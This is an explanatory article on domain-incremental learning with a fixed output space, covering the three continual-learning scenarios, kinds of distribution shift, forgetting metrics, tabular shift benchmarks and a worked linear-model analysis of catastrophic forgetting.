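# Domain-incremental learning with a fixed output space: distribution shift, forgetting and reliability

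## What is domain-incremental learning?

Domain-incremental learning is a branch of machine learning in which one model learns to do the same job under a series of different conditions. Only the inputs change, while the possible answers and their meanings stay the same. Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning without Continual Training*, give the example of a diagnostic model that moves from one hospital to another, where the scanners, imaging protocols and patients differ but the diagnostic task does not. A neural network trained on the new conditions usually gets worse at the old ones. Researchers treat this problem as part of continual learning, the study of models that learn step by step from data whose distribution changes over time.

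### Classifiers, distributions and forgetting

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label y from a list, such as "car" or "pedestrian". Ordinary supervised learning assumes that every example is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution P over pairs (x, y), which describes how often each sort of photograph appears with each label. The standard method, as described in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017), is to choose the f with the smallest average error on the training examples. If future examples also come from P, that f should do well on them. For a neural network, choosing f means adjusting its parameters (often millions of numerical weights) in small steps that lower the error.

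Now suppose the photographs come from a car's camera, all taken by day, and the engineers later collect a second batch at night. The objects are the same, but the pixels look very different. Day and night are two *domains*, which are sources or conditions of data, each with its own distribution of inputs. The easiest way to get a model that works at night is to continue training the daytime model on the night images alone, which is called fine-tuning.

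Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025), in *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*, trained an object detector on synthetic daytime driving scenes, then fine-tuned it on night scenes. Its mean average precision (on a scale of 0 to 100) on day images fell from 36.23 to 28.76 after fine-tuning, while its score on night images reached 35.29. A detector trained on both sets at once scored 36.41 by day and 34.24 by night.

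So one network has room for both. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) make the same point in general in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*: if a network can learn two datasets mixed together, limited capacity can't be the reason it forgets one when trained on them in sequence. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting, and its size surprised people. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small parameter changes made for new data would mostly cancel out in their effect on old skills. A few years later McCloskey and Cohen, and separately Ratcliff, showed that even a little training on new data could wreck earlier learning.

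People often retrain on all the data, old and new. The 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues describes companies that periodically retrain the whole network from scratch, at great expense. But the old data may be gone, too bulky to keep, or private, so research on domain-incremental learning usually assumes it is unavailable. In the set-up that *Language as an Anchor* (2025) formalises, the model passes through T domains in order. At each step, or *task*, it has access only to the current domain's training data, and it is then tested on every domain so far. Testing on earlier domains separates the problem from domain adaptation, where only performance on the new domain counts, as Casciotti, Mulimani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Sound Classification. A DCASE 2026 Challenge task*.

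### The three scenarios

For some years researchers compared methods for reducing forgetting under quite different test conditions, and a method that did very well in one paper could fail badly in the next. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) traced much of the confusion to whether the model is given the task each test example belongs to and, if not, whether it must infer the task.

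The definitions now in common use come from *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022). The paper describes each example by an input x from the set X, a label y from the set Y, and a context c from the set C. A context is one of the distributions that the data can come from. In domain-incremental learning, each context is a domain. The three types differ in the mapping the model has to learn.

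- Task-incremental learning, f: X × C → Y. The model receives the input together with its context, and returns the label.
- Domain-incremental learning, f: X → Y. The model receives the input alone and returns the label. It never has to name the context.
- Class-incremental learning, f: X → C × Y. The model receives the input alone and has to return both, which in practice means picking one class out of all the classes seen so far.

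Their running example is Split MNIST. MNIST contains 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and the split version divides the ten digits into five pairs, which the network learns one pair after another. The scenarios can use the same images in the same order and differ only in the question the network must answer at test time.

| Scenario | Question at test time, for an image of a 4 | Possible answers |
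|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | This comes from the pair 4 and 5. Which of the two is it? | 2, from a known pair |
| Domain-incremental | Is it the first or the second digit of its pair, whichever pair that is? | 2, the same for every pair |
| Class-incremental | Which digit is it? | 10 |

If the digits are paired in their natural order (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), the domain-incremental question is whether a digit is even or odd, which is a rather artificial thing to ask about handwriting. The experiments paired the digits at random, so "first of its pair" was an arbitrary group of five digits. *Three types of incremental learning* acknowledges that benchmarks made by splitting up classes are less realistic under domain-incremental assumptions. In a clearer example from its supplement, a model learns cats and chickens, then dogs and ducks, and the domain-incremental question is whether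 a picture shows a mammal or a bird.

A fixed output space means that the set of possible answers, and the meaning of each answer, stay the same at every step. All domains therefore usually share a single output layer, as *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes. Not every answer has to appear in every domain. In the sound-classification challenge that Casciotti and colleagues ran, systems always chose from the same ten classes, but the development test recordings contained only eight of them in one domain and nine in another.

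Whether the *frequencies* of the answers may change is less settled. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018), which arrived at a parallel three-way division, lets only the distribution of inputs differ in its domain scenario and holds the distribution of labels constant. The mapping X → Y contains no such condition. It does, however, presuppose that one input has one right answer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato observe that the same input can appear in two tasks and require different targets, in which case a description of the task is what tells them apart. A domain-incremental model has no such description, so if the rule from inputs to labels changes and the input gives no clue to its domain, no function of x alone can be right in both places. (The different kinds of shift are the subject of the next section.)

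Real problems also mix the scenarios. Narayanan and colleagues point to chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, when models had to handle a new diagnosis as well as variation in hospitals, scanners and patients. The change of hospital is domain-incremental, but the new diagnosis is class-incremental because it enlarges the output space.

### Why not one network per domain?

The obvious way to prevent overwriting is to train one network on day images, freeze it, and train another on night images. In task-incremental learning this removes forgetting completely, because every input comes with its context, which identifies the right network to use. Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that the challenge there is really to outperform separate networks by sharing what the tasks have in common, rather than to prevent forgetting.

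In domain-incremental learning, incoming images aren't labeled by domain, so a system with a separate network for each domain has to choose which one to use. If a night image goes to the day network, the answer will be bad even though the night network is intact. Learning to make this choice, a mapping X → C, is itself a class-incremental problem, as the supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* points out, because the selector has to distinguish a growing number of domains without being trained on them together. Separate networks therefore can't guarantee the absence of forgetting in this scenario. For systems with a small add-on module per domain, *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026) describes two options: fusing the modules into one, which may bring back forgetting, or selecting among them from the input, which can be hard.

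Some domains are harder to tell apart than others. Muralidhara and colleagues trained a tiny autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it) for each domain, and assigned each test image to the domain whose autoencoder rebuilt it with the least error. Because each autoencoder is trained separately, learning a new domain doesn't impair the ones trained for earlier domains. The method made no mistakes when separating clear daytime streets from a set of night, snow, rain and fog scenes. On five simulated conditions it chose the right domain only 77% of the time, but the system's average score at labelling every pixel was 81.53, against 82.56 for joint training. Muralidhara and colleagues argue that the errors did little harm because when two domains look alike, it hardly matters which network handles the image. In fog, the system scored slightly higher than the dedicated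 fog network.

The sound challenge was harder. Casciotti and colleagues supplied a baseline that keeps a separate set of normalisation layers (layers that rescale the network's internal signals) for each domain. It passes each recording through every set and keeps the answer with the least uncertainty. It averaged 63.8% on the two domains with development data when the organisers told it which layers to use, and 52.5% when it had to choose them itself. The trained layers were the same in both cases, so the drop of about eleven points came from not knowing the domain. Twenty-one teams entered, and the best reached 79.6% over all three domains, against 60.3% for the baseline. The winning team froze a compact expert network after each stage and combined the features of all the experts, so the system did not have to rely on a single one. The organisers still name domain selection as a major bottleneck.

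Another reason to doubt this approach is that the task doesn't require the model to identify the domain. For example, a model that recognises pedestrians in any light has solved the task even if it can't tell the time of day.

### The set of domains and the stream of data

Domains can change gradually and recur, as day and night do. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) assumed clear boundaries between tasks during training and acknowledged that their scenarios did not apply without them. The 2022 paper removes this restriction by separating two things that the usual benchmarks combine.

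The *context set* is the collection of underlying distributions, one distribution D(c) for each context c. The *data stream* is the sequence of batches e(1), e(2), and so on that the model actually receives, with free access to the current batch only. Each observation i in batch t comes from a mixture of the distributions:

e(t)[i] ~ Σ over c of p(c; t, i) · D(c)

Here p(c; t, i) is the probability that this observation comes from context c. At noon the probability of "day" is 1. At dusk "day" and "night" might each have probability one half, and by the next morning the probability of "day" is 1 again. The probabilities determine how the data change among the contexts in the set. The usual benchmark is the special case in which each batch in the sequence is the whole training set of one domain. Contexts can also be continuous, such as the angle by which an image is rotated.

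The paper's supplement describes such a stream, built from Split MNIST, with 10,000 batches of 128 images. The share of each pair of digits rises from zero over 1,000 batches, stays at its peak for 1,000, and falls over another 1,000 while the next pair comes in. The first pair returns at the end. All three questions in the table above still make sense for this stream, but methods can no longer wait for a boundary, for instance to store a copy of the network before a new task begins. Some methods had to do this at arbitrary intervals of 100 batches instead. The definition of domain-incremental learning covers only the test. Whether the model is given domain labels or boundaries during *training* is a separate matter, and the paper recommends that experimenters state it explicitly.

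### Measuring what a model keeps

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato record results in a matrix R, in which R(i, j) is the test accuracy on domain j after training stage i. Take three domains, A, B and C, learned in that order, with accuracies in per cent:

| | Test on A | Test on B | Test on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 (A) | 90 | | |
| After stage 2 (B) | 70 | 88 | |
| After stage 3 (C) | 60 | 80 | 85 |

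*Average final accuracy* is the mean of the last row, (60 + 80 + 85) / 3 = 75.

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines *forgetting* as the model's best earlier accuracy on a domain minus its current accuracy, averaged over the earlier domains. A has lost 90 − 60 = 30 points and B has lost 88 − 80 = 8, so forgetting is 19 points. C doesn't count because no domain has come after it.

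*Backward transfer* is the average change in accuracy on earlier domains from just after training on each one to the end of all training. It is the mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over all domains j before the last stage T. In this example, it is (−30 − 8) / 2 = −19. A positive value would mean that later training had improved accuracy on earlier domains on average.

The two measures differ only in sign in this example because accuracy on each domain peaked right after its own training. Their sizes differ when the peak comes later. Chaudhry and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a task whose accuracy goes 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3 because it is measured from the peak, while backward transfer is −0.2 because it is measured from the start and so misses the early gain. Accuracy can also rise and fall in real sequences. *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation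 in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) fine-tuned a network on clear weather, then rain, then night, and forgetting of clear weather fell from 33.2 points after rain to 27.8 after night.

Average accuracy alone can't distinguish forgetting from a failure to learn. In an extreme example from the 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues, a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as a model with those scores reversed, although the first model has forgotten everything and the second has learned nothing new. If the test sets differ greatly in size, a pooled score also mostly reflects the largest domain, which is why *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) scores each of its four image domains separately and then takes the mean.

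An accuracy of 75 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The usual lower reference is plain fine-tuning, which trains on one domain after another without protecting old skills. The usual upper reference is joint training on all the domains at once. Many authors call these references bounds, but results can fall outside them. When Muralidhara and colleagues moved from clear streets to bad weather and darkness, the fine-tuned model scored 61.80 on the new conditions, while the joint model scored 61.36. Two methods intended to reduce forgetting averaged 36.93 and 44.79 over both domains, well below the 51.70 of plain fine-tuning.

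## Which changes between tasks count as a distribution shift?

A distribution shift is any difference between two domains in P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Winter light, a flu epidemic and a new definition of a disease all change P(x, y). A single model can learn to handle winter light, but it may be unable to fit both the old and new definitions of the disease. To tell such cases apart, researchers split the joint distribution into two factors and ask which has changed.

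### Two ways to split a distribution

The split works in either direction:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be factored as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y). In the first, P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. In the second, P(y) is how often each label occurs, and P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs with that label. The standard kinds of shift are defined by which of these factors change.

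- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. (A covariate is a statistician's word for an input variable.)
- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) changes. Some authors also require P(x) to stay fixed.

Covariate shift alone can greatly increase a model's error rate. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes errors on 5% of bright images and 25% of dark ones. In summer 80% of the images are bright, so the overall error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9%. In winter only 20% are bright, so the error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 21%. The error more than doubles even though neither the detector nor the definition of a pedestrian has changed.

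*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula for dividing up such a loss. Let Z₀(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under the old rule and Z₁(x) its expected loss under the new rule, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the old and new data. Then:

E₁[loss] − E₀[loss] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The bracketed difference is the covariate part, and the last term is the part due to a changed rule. For the winter images, the two parts are 12 points and 0 points. If the city also began to count people on scooters as pedestrians, and this raised the error on dark images by 5 points to 30%, the last term would be 0.8 × 5 = 4 points and the total error would be 25%.

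We can't tell from the formula whether retraining would help, because dark images may be hard for any model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measure how much it could help with relative regret, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They divide the old model's error in the new domain by the lowest error that any model of the same type could reach there, and subtract one. If the best possible winter detector also errs 21% of the time, relative regret is zero and training on winter images wouldn't lower the error. If the best one errs 14% of the time, relative regret is 50%.

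Label shift can change how often a medical test's positive results are right. Suppose a test detects 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy people (its specificity). If half of the 1,000 people tested are ill, it flags 450 ill people and 50 healthy ones, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. If only 100 of the 1,000 are ill, it flags 90 ill people and 90 healthy ones, so a positive result is right half the time.

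Ill and healthy people respond to the test as before, and its overall accuracy is 90% in both groups, but P(ill | positive) has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5. This follows from Bayes' theorem, P(y|x) = P(x|y) · P(y) / P(x). If P(x|y) stays fixed while P(y) changes, P(y|x) has to change wherever the same input can come from more than one label. At a prevalence of 5%, a positive result is right only 32% of the time, so the best guess for someone who tests positive becomes "healthy".

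The kinds of shift are defined separately but often overlap. Label shift usually changes the rule from inputs to labels, P(y|x), and covariate shift usually changes the label frequencies (if dark images contain fewer pedestrians, winter data with more dark images will too). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes joint shifts, in which both P(x) and P(y|x) change, as more common than not in medicine.

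The rule can also change while every label keeps its meaning. The same healthcare paper mentions revised treatment protocols, after which patients with the same recorded features have different outcomes. Another cause is a variable that nobody recorded. If c is the missing variable, then

P(y|x) = Σ over c of P(y|x, c) · P(c|x)

and P(y|x) changes whenever P(c|x) does, even if P(y|x, c) is the same everywhere. Imagine that people of a certain age and weight have a 30% risk of a disease if they smoke and a 10% risk if they don't, and that the records omit smoking. In a town where half of them smoke the risk given the recorded inputs is 20%, and in a town where a tenth of them smoke it is 12%. "Ill" means the same thing in both towns.

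### Same answers, same frequencies, same meaning

Definitions of domain-incremental learning usually include the condition that the outputs "stay the same". This can mean that the list of possible answers is the same, that each answer is as common as before, or that each answer has the same meaning. Any of these can fail without the others.

| Change between two domains | Same list of answers? | Same frequencies? | Same meaning? |
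|---|---|---|---|
| Dry streets to wet streets, equally busy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| City streets to motorways with hardly any pedestrians | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annotators swap two equally common labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| A clinic lowers its threshold for "high blood pressure" | Yes | No | No |
| Biologists add a newly found species to a frog classifier | No | No | Yes, for the old species |

*Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* distinguished the list of possible labels from how often each label occurs. In its version of Split MNIST, a single output layer guarantees that tasks share the same list, and an equal number of images per digit guarantees the same frequencies. Some later work conflated the two. *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* (2023) states that the output space "(and hence the corresponding probability distribution)" remains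 the same across tasks. This inference does not follow, because two hospitals can choose from the same ten diagnoses and see them in very different proportions.

In *Continual Learning for Class- and Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, Kalb, Roschani and colleagues (2022) explicitly require label frequencies to stay the same between tasks. Semantic segmentation means labelling every pixel of an image. They define its domain-incremental form by P(X¹) ≠ P(X²) and P(Y¹) = P(Y²). Their experiment moves from BDD100k, a set of driving scenes that includes night and bad weather, to Cityscapes, which has only city streets by day in cloudy or sunny weather. They argue that the datasets meet the requirement because they share a labelling policy and have similar class distributions. A shared labelling policy keeps the meaning of the labels the same, but it does not affect how often each class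 appears. Their own chart shows that riders, bicycles and motorcycles are more common in Cityscapes, so the condition holds only approximately, even though the datasets were chosen to satisfy it.

By contrast, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Imbalanced Domain-Incremental Learning through Dual-Balance Collaborative Experts*, fix the list of labels but let P(y) differ between domains, because some classes are harder to collect in some conditions. For example, the data contain far fewer traffic signs in extreme weather than in normal weather.

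The looser definition, which fixes the output space but lets label frequencies vary, is better for practical purposes. Requiring equal frequencies would exclude a move from city streets to motorways, which most people would regard as a typical change of domain.

The strict version is still useful in experiments because it isolates changes in appearance. Li and colleagues show what happens without that control by tracking accuracy on the first domain of DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, while training continued on the other five. A method that shared its trainable parts across all domains lost accuracy on classes that had been common in the first domain, but gained accuracy on classes that had been rare there, since later domains supplied more examples of them. A method with separate parts for each domain forgot less about the common classes but gained nothing on the rare ones.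 A single forgetting score would average the changes on common and rare classes together.

### Virtual drift and real drift

Research on data streams uses different terms for the same distinctions, which Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021) brought into continual learning in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*. *Real concept drift* is a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays fixed. Their example is a recommendation system whose user changes mood and prefers different items. *Virtual drift*, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays fixed.

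They divide virtual drift into two types. In *domain drift*, P(x) changes but P(y|x) and P(y) do not, so the model sees new examples of known classes. Their example of a fixed label set is a city camera that keeps improving at telling "bicycle" from "no bicycle". In *virtual concept drift*, P(y) changes, typically because new classes arrive. They match domain drift with what they call lifelong learning, where the output space is fixed, and virtual concept drift with incremental learning, where it grows.

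This scheme is helpful, but it has two problems. First, Lesort and colleagues equate virtual concept drift with label shift and say that it leaves P(y|x) unchanged. The medical test example shows that label shift changes P(y|x) when classes overlap. The claim does hold in their main case, where each new class has inputs that no earlier class had. Second, their formal conditions for lifelong learning allow the new labels to be a subset of the old ones. If a class is missing, P(y) has changed, which their definition of domain drift rules out.

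One of their examples also seems to be in the wrong category. They present weather prediction under global warming as a case of domain drift, and explain that the weather's dynamics change. But if the same observations now lead to different weather the next day than they once did, then P(y|x) has changed, which makes this a case of real drift.

Authors also use the terms "shift" and "drift" differently, so the formula in a paper is a safer guide than the term. In *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning*, Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort (2022) reserve "shift" for sudden changes and "drift" for gradual ones, while Lesort and colleagues allow a drift to be abrupt. Li and colleagues factor the joint distribution as P(y) · P(x|y) and call a change in P(x|y), such as photographs giving way to sketches, "concept drift". Researchers who study data streams would normally call that example virtual drift,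 because a sketch of a dog still gets the label "dog".

### When the same input has two right answers

A domain-incremental model receives only the input x, so real drift can make zero error impossible. Suppose two domains have the same distribution of inputs and count equally in the average, and that 20% of inputs have opposite labels in the two domains. The model gives one answer for each of those inputs, and an answer that is right in one domain is wrong in the other. Its average error is at least one half on the conflicting inputs, and so at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% overall. More generally, if a fraction q of inputs conflict and the domains have weights w and 1 − w, the minimum error is q · min(w, 1 − w). In this example, weights of 80% and 20% would lower the minimum to 4%, which the model reaches by always predicting the heavier domain's label.

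No training method can get below this floor. Joint training doesn't help, and neither does a larger network or more data.

The floor also distorts measurements of forgetting. A model that learns A perfectly and then B perfectly ends with errors of 20% on A and 0% on B. Its forgetting score is 20 points, even though its average error of 10% is the lowest any model could achieve. A method that preserved every old answer would have no forgetting but would get 20% of B wrong. Liu and colleagues describe the same trade-off for models deployed in a new place, which may have to do worse elsewhere to do well there.

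What to do about it depends on whether the old answers still matter. Lesort and colleagues give the example of a disease classifier after an update to medical terminology. If the new terms replace the old ones, the model ought to forget. If both remain in use, it should keep both, and then it needs some way to know which one a user wants. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, judge a learner by its long-run average reward, and conclude that losing information which never becomes relevant again is not "catastrophic". On that view a high forgetting score on an abandoned terminology is harmless. (A fact that changes poses the same problem for a language model, since the question keeps its wording while the right answer does not.)

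Two things can remove the error floor. One is a visible difference between the two domains' conflicting inputs. For example, if one clinic prints its name on every scan, a function of x can give each domain its own answer. The other is recording the missing variable. Liu and colleagues recommend looking for a feature C that makes P(y|x, C) stable across domains.

Not every change in P(y|x) creates a conflict. The two towns with different numbers of smokers have disease risks of 20% and 12%, so "healthy" is the best single guess in both. A classifier that only names the most likely answer doesn't need to change its answer between towns, but a stated risk of 20% would be wrong in the town where the risk is 12%.

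### Cases that strain the definitions

Split MNIST satisfies Kalb and colleagues' strict definition, and no image changes its label. But when digits are paired at random, the label "first of its pair" may mean a 3 in one task and a 7 in the next. Van de Ven and colleagues acknowledge that whether two digits belong to the same class here depends on perspective.

Calling this concept shift would be odd, because one consistent rule covers all ten digits. But the shared label means only that the experimenter put a digit in that group. Someone who has learned to recognise pedestrians by day can make a good guess at night, whereas someone who knows that 3 belongs to the first group has no basis for guessing where 7 belongs. In Permuted MNIST, the labels keep their ordinary meaning, since a 7 is always labelled 7. However, each task applies its own fixed scrambling to the pixels, and *Re-evaluating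 Continual Learning Scenarios* points out that the scrambled inputs are highly uncorrelated between tasks. Knowing what a digit looks like in one task is therefore of little help in the next.

Checking whether P(y|x) is the same in two domains requires inputs that occur in both. If domain A contains only the digits 0 and 1 and domain B only 2 and 3, then P(y|x) in A is undefined for every image in B. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that this mismatch makes the usual measure of concept shift ill-defined and impossible to estimate, and proposes a replacement that remains well defined, with an estimator for finite samples. Day and night photographs also have almost no exact inputs in common, so the claim that P(y|x) is the same for both relies on a human judgement that a pedestrian should get the same label in either.

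A change in labelling policy can alter the set of possible answers as well as their meaning. When doctors split one disease into two, old cases need new labels and the output space grows. This kind of change can be harder to notice in segmentation datasets. Lesort and colleagues note that annotators may first mark an object as "background" and later give it its own class, so identical pixels get a different label. A knowledge graph that gains new entities also gains possible answers, even if its old facts stay true.

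At the other extreme, there may be no shift at all. A hospital might treat each month's scans as a new task, but if the scanner, the patient population and the diagnostic rules are the same in February and March, both months' scans come from the same distribution and belong to one domain. The two samples will still differ by chance. With 1,000 scans a month from a population with equal numbers of men and women, the share of women will often differ by two percentage points or more between months. Distinguishing such differences from a real shift requires a statistical test, and *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for the joint distribution and for each of its four factors.

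Lesort and colleagues describe such streams by the probability α that the context stays the same from one step to the next. With α = 0.9, a context lasts ten steps on average, so most boundaries between steps involve no shift. A benchmark built on such boundaries would show little forgetting for almost any method.

### Which kind of shift is most common in real data?

The most direct evidence comes from tabular data. Liu and colleagues built a testbed called WhyShift from five datasets of US census and traffic records. They trained 22 kinds of algorithm on data from one place or year, tested them on another, and split each loss of accuracy into a part due to the change in P(x) and a part due to the change in P(y|x).

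The division relies on a shared distribution s(x), proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the input densities of the old and new domains. It is high only where both domains have plenty of data. The method first moves from the old inputs to the shared ones under the old rule, then switches to the new rule, then moves from the shared inputs to the new ones. For the summer and winter images, the shared distribution is half bright and half dark. The error rises from 9% to 15% in the first step, stays at 15% in the second, and rises to 21% in the third, so the whole increase is due to covariate shift.

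Their main examples were as follows.

| Data | Trained on → tested on | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of the loss due to a changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
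| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, artificially resampled by age | Mostly younger → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% |

Of the 169 pairs of domains where models lost more than eight points, 87.2% had over half of the loss attributed to a change in P(y|x), though the figure in the paper's introduction is 80%. Covariate shift was prominent only in the comparison between years and in the income data that the researchers resampled to produce it. Models lost 11.2 points on the resampled data, so covariate shift could hurt them, but it was not the usual shift between places. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an enlarged version of the study, covered eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods by its 2025 revision, and again found changes in P(y|x) to be the most common.

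Liu and colleagues suspect that the rule linking inputs to labels changes because the inputs are missing variables. In the income data, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. That label means the same in California and Puerto Rico, but the census inputs leave out much of what differs between the two economies. The rule changed most for college-educated people in business and education jobs.

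Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) found a different pattern in a second large benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They tested 19 types of model on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The loss of accuracy in the new domain rose with the change in label frequencies (correlation about 0.7) and had no clear relation to their measures of covariate or concept shift. They also say that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of label, covariate and concept shift.

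The two results conflict less than they seem to. WhyShift has only two categories of shift, and because label shift usually changes P(y|x), some of what Liu and colleagues attribute to a changed rule may be label shift. The choice of domains also matters. One TableShift task is to predict whether people will repay a loan, and its domains are separated by an outside estimate of credit risk, which almost guarantees different repayment rates. Performance fell by 22.58 points on that task, compared with 1.25 for predicting income across regions. A correlation over 15 tasks, all selected because they showed a loss, also can't establish that label frequencies were the cause.

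A controlled experiment in *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) gives a reason for caution about that explanation. The experiment varied label frequencies and input noise separately in the training data for a three-class problem. Shifting the frequencies by up to roughly the distance from equal thirds to a 70/20/10 split lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. Moderate input noise lowered it by about two points, and slightly stronger noise caused severe failures. Label frequencies matter little when the classes are easy to tell apart, but they matter a good deal when the classes overlap, as they tend to in loan or patient records.

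None of these tabular benchmarks measured shifts between image domains, which domain-incremental learning usually studies. Liu and colleagues expect changes in P(y|x) to be rarer between image domains, because people label an image by looking at it, so the pixels contain most of what is needed to predict the label. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable for pedestrians and traffic signs, but weaker for a medical scan whose label comes from a later biopsy or from the patient's survival, since that outcome may depend on things the scan doesn't show.

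## Why does a network forget when the labels keep their meaning?

A neural network uses the same weights for day and night images. Training on night images adjusts those weights to lower the error on night images, without accounting for day images. The changes can make the network less accurate on day images, which researchers call interference. This can happen even when the labels mean exactly the same thing in both domains.

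### What one training step does to old data

One training step on the new domain changes the weights w by −η · g_new, where g_new is the gradient of the new domain's loss (the direction in which that loss rises fastest) and η is the step size. For a small step, the loss on the old domain changes by about

ΔL_old ≈ −η · (g_old · g_new)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step lowers both losses. If they point in opposing directions, the old loss goes up.

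*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) tracked the angle between the gradients while varying the second task from a copy of the first to its exact reverse. As the second task approached the reverse, the gradients became more opposed and forgetting increased. Reversing a task changes the right answers, so this is a harsher test than a change of domain. The paper treats the angle as a local diagnostic rather than a full theory of forgetting. This caution makes sense because once a model has fully learned the old domain, its loss there is at a minimum and g_old is zero, so the formula predicts no harm from the next step. The harm builds up as the weights move away from that minimum. Measuring that buildup requires a model simple enough to follow through a whole training run.

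### Two domains in a linear model

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies forgetting in a linear model, f(x) = w · x. Its motivating example is a pedestrian detector that engineers train in one country and then ship to another. A single set of true weights w* gives the right answer, y = w* · x, in every domain, so the rule from inputs to labels never changes.

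If the labels contain no noise, the model has more weights than each domain's data can determine, and training continues until the loss on the current domain is zero, then gradient descent ends at the weights nearest to its starting point that fit the current data. It does not change the weights in any direction that the data don't cover.

The smallest case has two weights, with w* = (1, 1), and one input per domain. Domain A's input is (1, 0), and its right answer is 1. Training on A moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which gives the right answer for A. The second weight stays at 0 instead of reaching 1 because nothing in A depends on it. The unlearned part of w* has length a, which is 1 here.

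Domain B has the input (0.71, 0.71), at an angle of 45° to A's. The correct output is 1.41, but the model gives 0.71. Raising only the second weight, to reach (1, 1), would make the model correct on both domains, but B's data isn't enough to identify that solution. Training instead splits the correction equally between the two weights and ends at (1.5, 0.5). The model is now correct on B, but its output for A is 1.5 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.25.

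The same steps work for any angle θ between two inputs of length 1:

1. After training on A, the difference between w and w* is perpendicular to A's input and has length a.
2. This difference causes an error of size a · sin θ on B's input. Training on B removes it by moving the weights a distance a · sin θ along B's input.
3. A fraction cos θ of that movement lies along A's input, so the error on A becomes a · sin θ · cos θ.

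The squared error on A is therefore

a² · sin²θ · cos²θ = a² · sin²(2θ) / 4

| Angle between the domains | Squared error on A after training on B |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 |
| 10° | 0.03a² |
| 45° | 0.25a² |
| 80° | 0.03a² |
| 90° | 0 |

Evron and colleagues average the error over both domains, which halves these figures because the error on B is zero. Forgetting is worst when the domains are moderately different. If they are nearly identical, there is little to correct, so sin θ is small. If they are very different, there is a lot to correct, but the correction barely affects predictions on the old inputs, so cos θ is small.

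Real domains have many inputs, so it takes several angles to describe how the directions spanned by one domain relate to those spanned by another. Evron and colleagues prove that two domains cause no forgetting, whatever their labels, if and only if each of these angles is 0° or 90°.

Forgetting also depends on the order of the domains. Suppose there are ten domains, each at 10° to the one before, so that the last is at 90° to the first. Training on the first and then directly on the last would cause no forgetting, but training on all ten in order with the same update rule leaves a squared error on the first domain of a² · cos¹⁸(10°), or about 0.76a². Each update removes only a little of the remaining error and turns the rest towards the first domain's input. Evron and colleagues prove that long sequences with similar neighbours and a distant last domain can push forgetting arbitrarily close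 to its maximum.

Returning to old domains reduces the error on them, but more slowly when the domains are similar. After five passes through A and B, the squared error on A is 0.001a² if the domains are 45° apart and 0.023a² if they are 10° apart.

### Is intermediate similarity the worst in practice?

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained a network on a first task, then on a blend of that task and a dissimilar one, and varied the proportions. Forgetting was greatest for intermediate blends.

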